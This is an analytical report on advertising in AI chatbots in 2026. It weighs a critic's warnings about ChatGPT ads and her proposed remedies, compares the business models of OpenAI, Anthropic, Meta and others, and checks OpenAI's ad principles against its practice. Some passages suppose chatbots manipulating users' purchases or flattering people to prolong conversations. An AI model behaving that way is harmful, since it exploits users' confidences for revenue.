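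The other claims about OpenAI are predictions, including the one about manipulation. Instagram ads offer a useful comparison. A Windows Central writer in their late thirties mentions getting a lot of hair replacement ads there, which Instagram could target by age alone. If the same writer had told ChatGPT how much losing hair upset them, and on which evenings it was worst, the system could choose both what to advertise and when. OpenAI could do this matching without showing the advertiser the conversation, so its promise to keep conversations private, which Fortune (2026) reported in January, would not prevent it.

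OpenAI did plan to use the archive of what people told ChatGPT for advertising. By its own description, quoted in the Reuters Institute's *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots*, the company matches ads to the topic of the conversation, past chats and earlier interactions with ads. It also promised to let people turn off personalised ads and to keep ads away from sensitive topics such as health. Hitzig predicts that these limits will weaken.

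Hitzig is probably too pessimistic when she says that nobody has the tools to understand the manipulation. OpenAI could randomly assign users to two groups, one shown ads based only on the current question and the other shown ads based on past chats as well. A month later, it could ask both groups whether they regretted their purchases. If the group with past chats reported more regret, especially among people who had confided something painful, that would be good evidence of manipulation. But only OpenAI could run this test, and the test would miss subtler effects, such as a model slowly becoming more encouraging about spending money.

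Her prediction that later versions will break the rules has no date. If OpenAI complies for a year, she can say the erosion has not started yet. The prediction becomes testable only with a list of changes that would confirm it: ads inside answers rather than below them, fainter labels, ads next to conversations about illness, advertisers receiving what users wrote, or a training process that rewards the model for ad revenue.

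### How much one precedent can support

SiliconANGLE called Hitzig's argument a slippery slope. The strength of such an argument depends on the reason for expecting each step to lead to the next. Hitzig's reason is that a company earns more with every rule it relaxes, while the harm to users is spread out and hard to see. This mechanism is plausible, and Facebook is the only example of it she works through.

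One example is weak evidence for a general rule, and weaker still when someone picks it because it went badly. Suppose either 80 or 30 per cent of ad-funded companies weaken their early promises, and both figures seem equally likely. If a company chosen at random has weakened its promises, the probability that the true figure is 80 per cent rises from 50 to 73 per cent. If someone instead searches ten companies for the worst one, they will almost certainly find a broken promise either way, so the probability rises only to 51 per cent. Facebook is one of the most notorious privacy cases in the industry, so choosing it is closer to picking the worst of ten than choosing at random.

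Facebook's record supports Hitzig's argument much better on privacy than on the votes. Still, the comparison shows that a company can make popular promises, become very profitable and then drop those promises while most of its users stay. That justifies asking OpenAI for more than promises, though it doesn't show how likely OpenAI is to break them.

### Is Google a better comparison?

On the day the essay appeared, Fidji Simo told the journalist Alex Heath that ChatGPT's ads would look much more like Google's than Facebook's, and that they would remain a minority of OpenAI's revenue "probably forever" (Heath, 2026). Simo ran OpenAI's products and had earlier helped build Facebook's ad business. Facebook earns nearly all its money from ads, so if Simo is right, OpenAI will depend on ads less than Facebook does.

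Google's search ads are matched to what people are looking for. Someone who types "running shoes for flat feet" probably wants to buy shoes, so Google can earn money from a shoe ad that the person clicks within seconds, without holding their attention all evening. Facebook's users mostly haven't come to buy anything, so Facebook has to guess what might tempt them, and it earns more the longer they scroll. People come to ChatGPT both to shop and for other reasons. The question about running shoes suits Google's model, but someone who writes that her husband has stopped speaking to her isn't shopping. An ad in that conversation would have to draw on her situation, much as Facebook's ads draw on a user's profile.

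Google's history is also less comforting than Simo's comparison suggests. In 1998 its founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, wrote that they expected search engines funded by advertising to be biased towards advertisers. Two years later Google launched its own ad system. By 2013 Federal Trade Commission staff were warning search companies that ads had become harder to tell apart from ordinary results. The Decoder also uses Google as an example in its criticism of OpenAI, claiming that Google's search ads have grown more intrusive "quarter by quarter", but it gives no figures.

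The Canadian policy clinic CIPPIC cites a study that found search engines had trouble over time dealing with product reviews written mainly to rank well. These pages made search worse, and many exist to earn money from ads or sales commissions. But their publishers were manipulating Google's ranking, which is different from Google selling the ranking to advertisers.

Google has kept its most important separation, which is that advertisers can buy labelled ads but not places in the ordinary results. In 2017 it even stopped scanning the contents of Gmail messages to personalise ads, though it kept showing ads in Gmail. Google's record suggests that ChatGPT's ads would become more numerous and less conspicuous, without its answers being for sale. This prediction is milder than Hitzig's, but the promise of clear labels would still weaken.

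The search engine DuckDuckGo has done better. For well over a decade, it has sold ads based on the words in a search rather than on a profile of the person. Its one embarrassment came in 2022, when a researcher found that its browser let some Microsoft trackers through because of a contract with Microsoft, its advertising supplier. Advertising put pressure on a promise even there, but publicity was enough to make DuckDuckGo remove most of the exemption within months.

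DuckDuckGo's central promise is easier to keep because the company doesn't store each person's search history, so it has no archive to exploit. OpenAI has such an archive and needs at least part of it for features people like, such as memory. In that respect, Facebook is the better comparison, even if ChatGPT's ads look more like Google's.

### A surcharge on business use

Hitzig's first remedy is a cross-subsidy, in which a company uses income from one group of customers to pay for serving another. Her example is a property website that uses AI to write listings and valuations, work it once paid people to do. The website would pay a surcharge to fund free or cheap access for everyone else.

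She compares this with a fund that the Federal Communications Commission runs to keep phone and broadband service affordable in rural areas and for poorer households. American telecom carriers must contribute a percentage of their revenue from interstate and international services, and most pass the cost on to customers. The rate rose from about 6% in 2000 to more than 36% in 2025, largely because that revenue shrank. A charge only on AI that replaces employees could likewise end up applying to less and less, since businesses would have a strong incentive to describe their use as something else. Charging for all business use would be simpler.

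Competition would make it difficult for one company to fund free users by charging businesses more. Suppose 750 million free users each cost 50 cents a month, or $4.5 billion a year, and the company's business customers spend $20 billion a year. Covering the free users would take a surcharge of 22.5 per cent. A rival with no free users could offer businesses the same service for 18 per cent less, and many would switch. To address this, the law could require every supplier to pay into a fund in proportion to its business revenue, as the telecom fund does. Suppliers would then draw on the fund according to how many free users they serve.

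Even a well-designed fund would not stop a company from taking the subsidy and still selling ads. To prevent that, lawmakers would have to attach a condition to the money, such as a ban on using free users' conversations to target ads. Hitzig does not mention such a condition, but without one the surcharge would pay for access and leave the incentive to manipulate users in place.

### A board that can say no

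Her second remedy would allow advertising but give a board of independent experts and users' representatives binding authority over which conversational data the company may use for targeted ads, what counts as a material change of policy, and what the company tells users. According to Communicate, the people in charge of making money from ChatGPT say they rank user trust first and revenue last, but nobody outside OpenAI can currently overrule them if they change that order.

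Hitzig points to German co-determination, under which workers elect up to half of the supervisory board at large companies such as Siemens and Volkswagen. The precedent shows that a law can give people other than the owners representation on a private company's board without ruining the company. But in most companies where workers hold half the seats, the chair has a second vote to break ties, and the shareholders can choose the chair if the two sides disagree. German workers can therefore delay and bargain, but they usually can't outvote the owners. Board seats also don't guarantee good oversight. Workers held half the seats on Volkswagen's supervisory board while the company was cheating on diesel emissions tests.

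Workers also have unions, a shared employer and a strong reason to vote, whereas ChatGPT's users are strangers to one another. When Facebook let its users vote, fewer than one in two hundred did. Most ChatGPT users may not feel strongly about ads either. Gizmodo cites a Forrester survey in which 83 per cent of people said they would keep using free ChatGPT with ads. This doesn't mean they approve of how OpenAI uses their data, but it suggests that few would campaign in a board election. Instead of holding elections, a company could choose users at random and pay them to serve, as courts do with jurors. Low turnout would then matter much less, because a random group can represent people who would never have voted.

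Meta's Oversight Board, her other example, is closer to the technology but has the wrong powers. It decides whether particular posts should stay up, and Meta has committed to carrying out those decisions. In 2021 it upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump but told the company to replace the indefinite ban with a defined penalty, which Facebook did. The board's wider policy recommendations do not bind Meta, and it does not control how Meta targets ads. When Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech in January 2025, the board criticised the changes but could not reverse them. Gizmodo writes that Meta has "routinely ignored and flouted" the board, which is unfair about the rulings on posts but closer to the truth about policy.

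A company has the most reason to refuse a board like the one Hitzig wants when the board would matter most. OpenAI might accept limits on ad targeting while ads are a small experiment, but its investors will object once ads bring in billions. This supports her view that it is best to act early. It also suggests that a voluntary board needs a charter that the company can't amend alone and that a court or regulator can enforce.

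### A trust for users' data

The third remedy would give control of users' data to a trust or cooperative with a legal duty to act in the users' interests. MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative, keeps members' health records in encrypted form, and each member chooses which research projects may use them. Members govern the cooperative through a general assembly and elect an ethics board that reviews each request.

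SiliconANGLE called this option "perhaps wishful thinking", and there are practical reasons to agree. A MIDATA member chooses to deposit records and occasionally receives a request from a research team. ChatGPT has to process a message to answer it, so OpenAI holds the data from the start. OpenAI's system also has to choose an ad within moments, which leaves no time for a member or an ethics board to consider the request.

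A trust could work with standing permissions instead. A member might allow ads based on shopping questions, refuse any based on health, and delete everything older than a month. OpenAI would still process the live conversation, but the trust would control the stored history and any advertising profile drawn from it, and its auditors would check that the ad system followed members' permissions. The trust would not control all the data, but it would control the part Hitzig fears most. It would also need funding, and fees from companies that use the data would give it a financial reason to approve their requests.

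Hitzig presents these remedies as options that tech companies can pursue. But the telecom fund and German co-determination work because legislatures made them compulsory. MIDATA serves only people who choose to join, and Meta designed the limits of its own Oversight Board. Her precedents therefore support legislation better than they support asking OpenAI to restrain itself. Of the three remedies, the board comes closest to solving the problem she describes, because the company would no longer have the power to change the rules for its own profit.

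### After the essay

OpenAI did not immediately respond when CNN (2026) asked about the essay. Altman was already defending the ads that week, but in response to a Super Bowl commercial in which Anthropic had mocked them.

Hitzig explained her decision in several interviews. In its podcast notes, The Times described her as "leaving the industry". She appeared on GBH's *Do Ads Ruin AI Search Results?*, a Boston radio programme, on 26 February. According to the programme's summary, she thinks ads bring a troubling incentive structure into AI.

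On 11 March Anthropic announced that it had hired Hitzig for its new research institute, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Her job is to connect the company's economic research to the training and development of its models, according to Anthropic. Anthropic competes directly with OpenAI and advertises its lack of ads, which readers may reasonably keep in mind when they weigh her motives. But she did not present Anthropic as the answer in her essay. She wrote that Claude has a small fraction of ChatGPT's users and a completely different revenue strategy, and she counted its top subscription among those that most people can't afford.

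Her public work has since shifted from users' private disclosures to workers' practical knowledge. In April, she spoke at Harvard with the law professor Yochai Benkler about AI and the concentration of power. The Berkman Klein Center's summary of the event describes AI systems absorbing practical knowledge that used to belong to workers and local communities, and power becoming concentrated along with it. This resembles the reasoning behind her surcharge, under which businesses that replace employees with AI would help pay for everyone else's access.

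## OpenAI's defence and the choices of other AI companies

Hitzig granted that AI is expensive to run and that ads can bring it to people who can't afford a subscription. This is also OpenAI's main defence. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), the 16 January post announcing the ads, OpenAI wrote that access to powerful AI would shape whether the technology expands opportunity or "reinforces the same divides". Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, made a similar case at the World Economic Forum in Davos that month.

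### What the ads would pay for

Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing, but OpenAI has to pay for the computing behind every reply. Suppose a chatbot has 100 users, and five of them pay $20 a month. If each subscriber costs $8 a month to serve, the company has $60 a month left for the other 95 people, or about 63 cents each. That is enough for a basic service costing 50 cents per person. A better model with higher limits might cost $1 per person, which would leave the company $35 short. To cover the gap, it could charge subscribers more and lose some of them, or earn about 37 cents a month from ads on each free user.

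The alternatives to ads also harm some users. If OpenAI cut costs by giving free users a weaker model or fewer messages, the people who can't pay would lose most. Even a cheap subscription excludes many of them. Advertisers pay more to reach richer people, so ads shown to Americans could help fund the service in poorer countries. That would be a cross-subsidy like the one Hitzig wants, but funded by advertisers instead of business users, and OpenAI could create it without waiting for a law.

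The argument fits the free service better than it fits ChatGPT Go, OpenAI's cheapest subscription. OpenAI first tried Go in India for 399 rupees a month and brought it to the United States at $8 on the day it announced the ads. Willison (2026) quotes the company's explanation that ads in the free and Go plans would let people use its tools "with fewer usage limits or without having to pay". Go subscribers pay and still see ads unless they move to a more expensive plan.

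OpenAI's claim about usage limits can be checked, because if ads pay for access, free users should get more messages or better models as ad revenue grows. In *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT ads*, OpenAI reports that one online retailer earned three times what it spent on its ads. That is evidence that the ads work for an advertiser, but it doesn't show whether they have given free users more messages or better models.

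### From "last resort" to launch

At Harvard in May 2024, Altman described ads as a last resort for OpenAI and said he found the combination of ads and AI uniquely unsettling. In June 2025, he said on OpenAI's podcast that he was not totally against ads, though he thought that letting advertisers pay to change ChatGPT's answers would destroy users' trust. His objection had narrowed from ads in general to ads that alter the answers, and OpenAI's advertising rules make the same distinction.

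He had never promised to keep ads out, so selling them broke no promise. But anyone reassured by the Harvard remark saw OpenAI change course only 20 months later. The reason was probably money, since OpenAI was spending far more than it earned and most of its huge audience brought in no revenue. This is compatible with a sincere wish to serve people who can't pay, because serving them is a large part of the cost.

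### The Super Bowl quarrel

In early February 2026, Anthropic released Super Bowl commercials with titles such as "Betrayal" and "Deception". The tagline was "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude," according to Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*. In one commercial, a young man asks a muscular trainer how to get a six-pack quickly. The trainer answers like a chatbot, asks for the man's details and then inserts an ad for insoles, with a discount code.

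Altman replied on 4 February in a post on X, which Tom's Guide's *'So clearly dishonest'* (2026) reprints in full. He called the commercials funny but dishonest, because OpenAI's most important advertising principle ruled out exactly what they showed. He was right about the principle, since OpenAI had said that its ads would be separate from the answers, and the trainer's plug is part of his answer. The commercial doesn't name ChatGPT, but viewers who had followed the news would have known which company it was about.

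The rest of Altman's reply was about access. He wrote that more people used ChatGPT for free in Texas than used Claude in the whole United States, which gave OpenAI "a differently-shaped problem". Texas has a little over 30 million people, so if he was right, Claude had fewer American users than that. He gave no figures, but Nate Elliott, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, also called Claude "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform" in MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*.

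Altman also wrote that Anthropic "serves an expensive product to rich people". This is a caricature, since Claude has a free version and OpenAI sells expensive subscriptions too. He then accused Anthropic of wanting to control what people do with AI, which has little to do with whether ads are good for users.

He did not use the post to answer Anthropic's more serious objection, which it had made in an essay rather than in the commercials. Anthropic argued that even ads kept separate from the answers would give a company a reason to maximise use. OpenAI had said elsewhere that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and puts users' trust ahead of revenue, as CMOtech reported. In March, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the ads had had no impact on OpenAI's "consumer trust metrics". That is mildly reassuring, but it comes from the company's own measurements, about six weeks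 into a test. People who don't know that a product is steering them also have no reason to report less trust in it.

### Anthropic's reasons for refusing

Anthropic promises in its essay *Claude is a space to think* that users will see no sponsored links beside their conversations, that advertisers will not influence Claude's replies, and that the replies will contain no product placements users didn't ask for.

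Anthropic gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot that they are sleeping badly. A chatbot without ads can explore stress, habits or the bedroom itself, depending on what seems most useful. An ad-funded chatbot also considers whether the conversation is a chance to sell something. The best advice will often also be the best sale, but when it isn't, the user may be unable to tell which one they got. Anthropic adds that researchers still have a poor understanding of how the goals set in training shape a model's behaviour, so an incentive to sell could have unintended effects.

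This example is about ads that influence answers, which OpenAI has also ruled out. The companies disagree about ads kept separate from answers. Anthropic writes that such ads would reward it for increasing the time people spend with Claude and "how often they return". OpenAI treats return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Anthropic thinks the most helpful conversation may be a short one that leaves the person with no reason to continue.

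Anthropic's last reason is close to the one Hitzig gave in her essay a week later. It expects advertising incentives to expand once a company builds them into its revenue targets, and eventually to blur limits that were once clear. It cites "the history of ad-supported products" without naming any, so it offers less evidence for this than Hitzig does.

Anthropic's stated position was less absolute than its commercials. It conceded that ads people choose to see might avoid some of the problems, and that other companies might reasonably decide differently. It also left itself free to change the policy, saying it would be open about its reasons if it ever needed to do so.

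In the essay's section on shopping, Anthropic leaves another gap by not saying whether it may take a commission. It wants Claude to help people find, compare and buy products, and says that the user rather than an advertiser should start any such interaction. Suppose someone asks Claude for running shoes and two shops sell the same pair at the same price, but only one pays Anthropic 5 per cent of each sale. The user started the conversation and would see no ad, yet Anthropic would earn more if Claude picked the shop that pays. This commission would conflict with Anthropic's stated wish for Claude's only incentive to be giving a helpful answer, but it would not clearly break any of the three commitments.

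### The pledge after the stock market listing

Anthropic applied to list its shares on 26 October 2026. Its registration document (S-1) contained no ad-supported plan or sponsored answers, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. The company raised $81.3 billion before trading began on 19 November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). After the listing, Digiday's *Anthropic says no to ads but Wall Street may have other ideas* reported that the company's position on ads was unchanged. In the prospectus, Anthropic told investors that it had "chosen not to introduce that pressure" into Claude. At the end of November, its *Plans & pricing* page listed a free plan and several paid ones.

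So the commitment still stands going into December 2026, ten months after Anthropic made it. Telling investors about it makes it somewhat more credible, because a company can get into legal trouble for misleading them. But a prospectus describes a company's plans at the time, and Anthropic could later announce new ones.

Digiday expects Anthropic to introduce advertising in Claude. Netflix dismissed advertising for years, then introduced a plan with ads in 2022 after losing subscribers, and Snap waited three years before running its first ad. These examples have the same weakness as Hitzig's use of Facebook, since Digiday chose companies that had changed course. Several of the sceptics it quotes also work in advertising technology. But one of them, Shirley Marschall, plausibly predicts that once Claude recommends products, retailers will offer to pay for a place in the recommendations.

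Anthropic's new shareholders can't force it to sell ads. The seven co-founders hold 50.1 per cent of the vote through a special share, and an independent trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). This arrangement protects the company's pledge not to sell ads for as long as the founders want to keep it. Mark Zuckerberg has controlled Facebook's votes since it went public, and he used that control to build its advertising business.

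The founders may come under pressure from costs instead. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, and $69.8 billion of that falls due within a year. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or $67.8 billion at an annual rate, which is slightly less than the amount due. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, which gives it time.

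Ads would barely help Anthropic pay bills of that size. Digiday reports that ChatGPT's ads reached $1 billion in annualised revenue in less than 200 days. Even if Anthropic matched that with its much smaller audience, ads would add about 1.5 per cent to its revenue. Anthropic might also lose business customers who pay for advice they can trust.

This supports Altman's reply better than his line about rich people did. Anthropic gives up little by refusing ads, while OpenAI would give up a way of earning money from hundreds of millions of people. That doesn't make Anthropic insincere or change the merits of its reasons. But ten months of keeping a promise that sacrifices little revenue is weak evidence that the company would keep one that sacrificed a lot. A better test would come if Claude acquired a large free audience while business revenue stalled. Anthropic warned investors that free users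 "may never convert to paid plans", and it has to pay for their use in the meantime.

### Meta, Google and xAI

Meta connected its chatbots to its advertising business before OpenAI showed any ads. In October 2025, Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalise the posts and ads they see on its apps, including Instagram. It gave the example of someone who chats about hiking and later sees ads for hiking boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about certain subjects, including health, religion and politics, to target ads. The policy did not initially apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. The chatbot can therefore be useful to advertisers without showing ads itself.

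Google was more cautious than OpenAI about putting ads in its chatbot, Gemini. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, said there were no plans for ads in the Gemini app and that he was surprised OpenAI had moved so early. But Google was already placing ads around the AI-written answers in its search engine. It earns most of its money from advertising, and the income from search ads lets it be patient with Gemini. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* points out that Anthropic has no advertising or cloud business to fall back on.

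Elon Musk's xAI has gone further in some respects. In July 2025 it added animated companions to its chatbot Grok, including Ani, a flirtatious character who becomes more intimate as the user keeps talking to her. The following month Musk told advertisers that they would be able to pay to appear in Grok's suggestions, which would help cover computing costs. That plan was closer to the example of the trainer and his insoles than anything OpenAI had announced.

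Forrester notes that Microsoft also had ads in its Copilot chatbot well before OpenAI's test. But OpenAI was the first to put them in a chatbot with an audience on the scale of Facebook's.

The table compares the three companies whose positions are clearest on all four points.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of income | Subscriptions and business customers | Usage fees, mostly from businesses | Advertising |
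| Ads in the chatbot | Yes, in the free and Go plans | No | Ads run mainly in its feeds |
| Chats used to target ads | Yes, including past chats unless the user turns this off | No | Yes, since December 2025, with some subjects and countries excluded |
| Position on engagement | Says it does not optimise for time spent, but tracks return visits | Says time spent and return visits may not reflect helpfulness | Trained its AI characters mainly to raise engagement |

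### Income that grows with use

Anthropic refuses ads, but it still has a financial interest in how much people use Claude. Of the $16.3 billion it earned in the first half of 2026, $13.1 billion came from customers who pay by the amount of work Claude does, according to Digiday's *Anthropic’s ad bill is soaring, according to IPO filing* (2026). These customers pay by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that the company expects such fees to remain the "substantial majority" of its revenue. In that sense, its income depends more directly on use than a subscription business's does.

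This could tempt a company to make its model use more tokens than it needs. Suppose a customer pays $5 per million tokens, and Claude can fix a bug with either one million tokens or two. The fix is the same, but Anthropic earns $10 instead of $5 if Claude uses two million.

Business customers are better placed than social media users to resist pressure to overuse a product. They can compare their bill with the work done, and many can cut their use or leave at short notice. More than 11,900 of them brought in at least $100,000 each over the year to September 2026, and the five largest accounted for about a quarter of revenue. Customers like these employ people to notice when a supplier's product costs too much. Companies also don't buy Claude to relieve loneliness, although their employees might use it that way.

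Their protection doesn't necessarily extend to the public. Some businesses build Claude into their own apps and pay Anthropic based on how much those apps use it. If such an app kept people talking by flattering them, its owner might earn more from ads or subscriptions, and Anthropic would earn more in fees. OpenAI was in a similar position when it supplied the model behind Replika. A supplier can set rules for the apps it serves, but it loses revenue by enforcing them.

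A company that charges a flat subscription has no direct reason to prolong a conversation, because each further message costs it money and brings in no extra revenue. But it does want subscribers to renew, and people are more likely to renew an app they use habitually than one they have forgotten. It also gains when subscribers reach their usage limits and move to a more expensive plan.

The charge that AI companies are repeating social media's mistakes therefore fits some firms much better than others. It fits Meta best, because the company trained its characters for engagement and uses AI chats to sell ads in the same feeds that got it into trouble before. OpenAI is similar enough to Meta that Hitzig's warning is reasonable, but it depends far less on ads. Anthropic has avoided advertising, but its income still grows with use.

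## ChatGPT's advertising promises and its practice, January to December 2026

Hitzig expected OpenAI's first ads to follow the company's rules and later ones to break them. OpenAI published those rules on 16 January 2026 in a post by Fidji Simo, so it is possible to compare them with what the company did next. There were five principles:

1. Mission alignment: OpenAI sells ads to support its mission and make AI more accessible.
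2. Answer independence: ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and they are always separate and clearly labelled.
3. Conversation privacy: OpenAI keeps conversations private from advertisers and never sells them users' data.
4. Choice and control: users can turn off personalisation and clear the data used for ads. OpenAI will always offer a way to avoid ads, including an ad-free paid plan.
5. Long-term value: "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." Users' trust and experience come before revenue.

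Hitzig's paraphrase made the fifth principle sound weaker than it is by adding "solely," a qualification that the published sentence doesn't have. But the principle covers only time spent, not daily use.

The post also described a first test. OpenAI would show ads to logged-in American adults on the free and Go plans, at the bottom of answers, when a product was relevant to the current conversation. It would not show ads to users under 18 or near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". Simo added that people might soon be able to ask an ad questions. The post qualified these plans with phrases such as "to start" and "during our test", whereas several of the principles use "always" or "never". OpenAI could therefore widen the test considerably without breaking a principle.

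### From an American test to 89 countries

The test began on 9 February. OpenAI used past chats to personalise ads from the start. This went further than its January plan for the test, although its promise of a switch to turn personalisation off had implied some personalisation. On 26 March the company announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand. By then its ad business had reportedly passed $100 million in annualised revenue.

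On 5 May OpenAI opened a trial version of Ads Manager, a website where businesses set up their own campaigns, according to Infobae's *OpenAI sumó a Magnite y PubMatic para vender los anuncios de ChatGPT* (2026). Until then advertisers had to go through OpenAI or one of its partners. Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’* reported that week that American advertisers could now also reach people who used ChatGPT without logging in. Five more countries had ads by 11 August, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced another 31 a week later.

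ChatGPT's ad revenue reached an annualised run rate of $1 billion at the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). That is about $83 million a month, or eight cents for each of the more than one billion people who used ChatGPT each week. If revenue grew by the same percentage every month from the level reported in March, OpenAI earned about $210 million from ads between March and August. Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers* put the company's ad revenue target at $2.5 billion, and AdExchanger's *At its first ever Cannes* reported that it had told investors to expect $100 billion within four years.

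On 21 October OpenAI added 26 countries, for a total of 89, and reported that more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns since February (*ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*). The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives 83 countries, up from 63 in September, but 83 is probably a slip, since 63 plus 26 is 89. It also describes 100,000 advertisers as using the platform "now", whereas OpenAI's figure would include advertisers that have since stopped.

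Most of the available outside figures describe the size of the business. Digiday's *Six thousand brands later, ChatGPT ads still have a conversion problem* (2026) cites estimates that 43.4 per cent of eligible users in the United States and 27.8 per cent in Mexico were seeing ads. So OpenAI could show many more ads without entering another country. The article also raises doubts about whether the ads lead to enough sales to satisfy advertisers.

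In November OpenAI made Aleph its exclusive sales partner in 44 countries, according to Monitorul de Galati's *ChatGPT introduce reclame în 44 de țări*. It also signed deals that month with the advertising technology companies Magnite and PubMatic, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*.

### How the system picks an ad

OpenAI's engineers described ChatGPT's ad system in a technical post on 21 October. It uses a language model called the orchestrator, which is separate from the model that writes ChatGPT's answers. The orchestrator tracks what a user wants over several turns of a conversation, as Osmundson (2026) reported in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*.

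Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* describes how ChatGPT selects ads. If someone asks about a two-day trip to Yosemite and later about a shoe brand's new products, the orchestrator might combine the two into the search query "shoes appropriate for hiking trip", although the user never connected them. The system retrieves ads that match the query, filters and scores them, and enters the best in an auction. It can also show no ad, which the engineers call "an ordinary, successful outcome".

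If personalisation is on, the orchestrator also uses what OpenAI calls nonsensitive information from past conversations. An ad can then appear in a later conversation about something else. In AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You*, Asad Awan, who leads product and engineering for OpenAI's ads, gives the example of hiking shoes that go on sale a few days after a user showed interest in them. The user might see the offer while asking ChatGPT to revise a work email.

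Awan calls the pricing "very similar" to a second-price auction, in which the winner pays only as much as it needed to beat the next bidder. Suppose Shop A bids $5 per click and the system predicts that 1 per cent of people will click its ad. Each showing is then worth 5 cents on average. Shop B bids only $3, but the system predicts that 2 per cent will click, so each showing of its ad is worth 6 cents and it wins. Shop B pays $2.50 per click, because 2 per cent of $2.50 is the 5 cents it had to match. This gives advertisers less reason to bid below what a click is worth to them. OpenAI also ranks ads by their relevance to the user and the quality of the advertiser's web page, so a high bid can lose to an ad that suits the user better.

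### What advertisers buy, and what they learn

At first, advertisers paid OpenAI according to how many times people saw their ads. OpenAI added payment per click in May and outcome-optimised bidding over the summer. In outcome-optimised bidding, the advertiser names a goal, such as a purchase, and OpenAI's system looks for users likely to take that step. OpenAI reported that these two methods accounted for most campaigns by the end of August.

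To find likely buyers, the system needs data on who has bought. A tracking pixel is a small piece of code on a shop's website that reports what a visitor does there after clicking an ad. OpenAI's Conversions API lets the shop's own computers send similar information. OpenAI also offers custom audiences. On other platforms, this usually means that an advertiser uploads a list of customers and the platform finds them among its users.

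These tools bring information about users into OpenAI from outside. The January privacy principle covers information going the other way, so it doesn't rule them out. But OpenAI tells users on its help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, that it shows ads using "information that stays within ChatGPT". That fits conversations well enough, but not a record of what someone bought from a shoe shop. OpenAI's European privacy policy allows it to use such records to personalise ads, according to Digiday's *OpenAI builds offerings on consent as it expands ChatGPT ads to Europe*.

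OpenAI did change its privacy policy of June 2025, which had ruled out processing personal data for "targeted advertising". In January, Hindustan Times' *Last resort to reality* (2026) argued that this policy was at odds with the new principles. The policy used the term as American state privacy laws define it, which generally means ads that draw on people's activity across other companies' sites. An ad chosen from a ChatGPT conversation would not count, so the contradiction was smaller than it looked. Purchase data from shops is much closer to what the laws describe. By May, OpenAI had revised the policy to cover the sharing of purchase data and its relationships with marketing partners, according to an Adweek report summarised in The AI Ad Economy's *OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions* (2026). The old wording was never one of the five principles, but users who had relied on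 it lost some protection within a year.

Advertisers still receive only totals, such as views, clicks, spending and conversions, and not users' conversations. Search Engine Journal reported that when Adweek asked whether advertisers would ever get reports on the prompts behind their ads, Vijaye Raji, the chief technology officer for OpenAI's applications, said they shouldn't expect any.

An advertiser could still guess quite a lot from a click. Advertisers write "context hints", short descriptions of the situations in which an ad might be useful. Suppose a furniture shop writes one ad for people moving out after a separation and another for people expecting a baby, and gives each ad its own link. If someone arrives through the first link and orders a bed, the shop has their name and address and can make a fair guess that they have separated. It can't be sure what they were discussing, because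 the hints don't guarantee where an ad appears. How good such guesses can be depends on how well OpenAI has kept its February promise to build guardrails against narrow targeting.

OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes Sponsored Agents, which the company began testing in September. These are chatbots that businesses pay for and that users can choose to open by clicking an ad. According to the help page, an advertiser sees only the messages users send to it directly. The agents are a large addition to a labelled box under an answer, but Simo had described something like them in January.

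### The missing sentence on time spent

In its 9 February post, OpenAI kept the heading "Long-term value" but changed the text under it to describe how ads help people discover products. It dropped the sentence about time spent. At the end of the post, the company's list of what would "always remain true" included only independent answers, private conversations and meaningful control. A suspicious reader might see this as a retreat after 24 days.

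OpenAI has left the pledge "We don't optimize for time spent" out of some announcements but has not withdrawn it. As of 23 October, its help page still listed all five principles, including that one, and linked to the January post. In November Benji Shomair, a vice-president in charge of making money from ChatGPT, said that the principles still shaped every decision about ad products, according to AdExchanger's *In OpenAI’s Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third*. Awan told AdExchanger in December that OpenAI was not using ads to keep people on ChatGPT for longer.

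It is harder to tell whether OpenAI keeps the pledge, because outsiders would need to know which measurements its managers use to choose between two versions of ChatGPT and how much weight they give each one. A rise in time spent on ChatGPT would not prove that the company had aimed for it, since people also spend longer with a product that has become more useful.

### Promise by promise

The table compares the January post with OpenAI's practice at the start of December. The first seven rows cover the principles and the last three cover the plans for the test.

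| January promise | Practice by December | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ads make AI more accessible | Free users who refuse ads get fewer messages and fewer tools | Not checkable |
| Ads do not influence answers | OpenAI describes separate systems for ads and answers | Not checkable |
| Ads are separate and labelled | Still the rule, including for new formats | Kept |
| Conversations stay private from advertisers, and OpenAI never sells user data | Advertisers get totals, plus any messages users send them | Kept in the published rules; data flows not checkable |
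| Users can turn off personalisation, clear ad data and avoid ads | Controls exist; Plus and Pro have no ads, and there is a limited free option without them | Kept |
| No optimising for time spent | OpenAI repeats the pledge | Not checkable |
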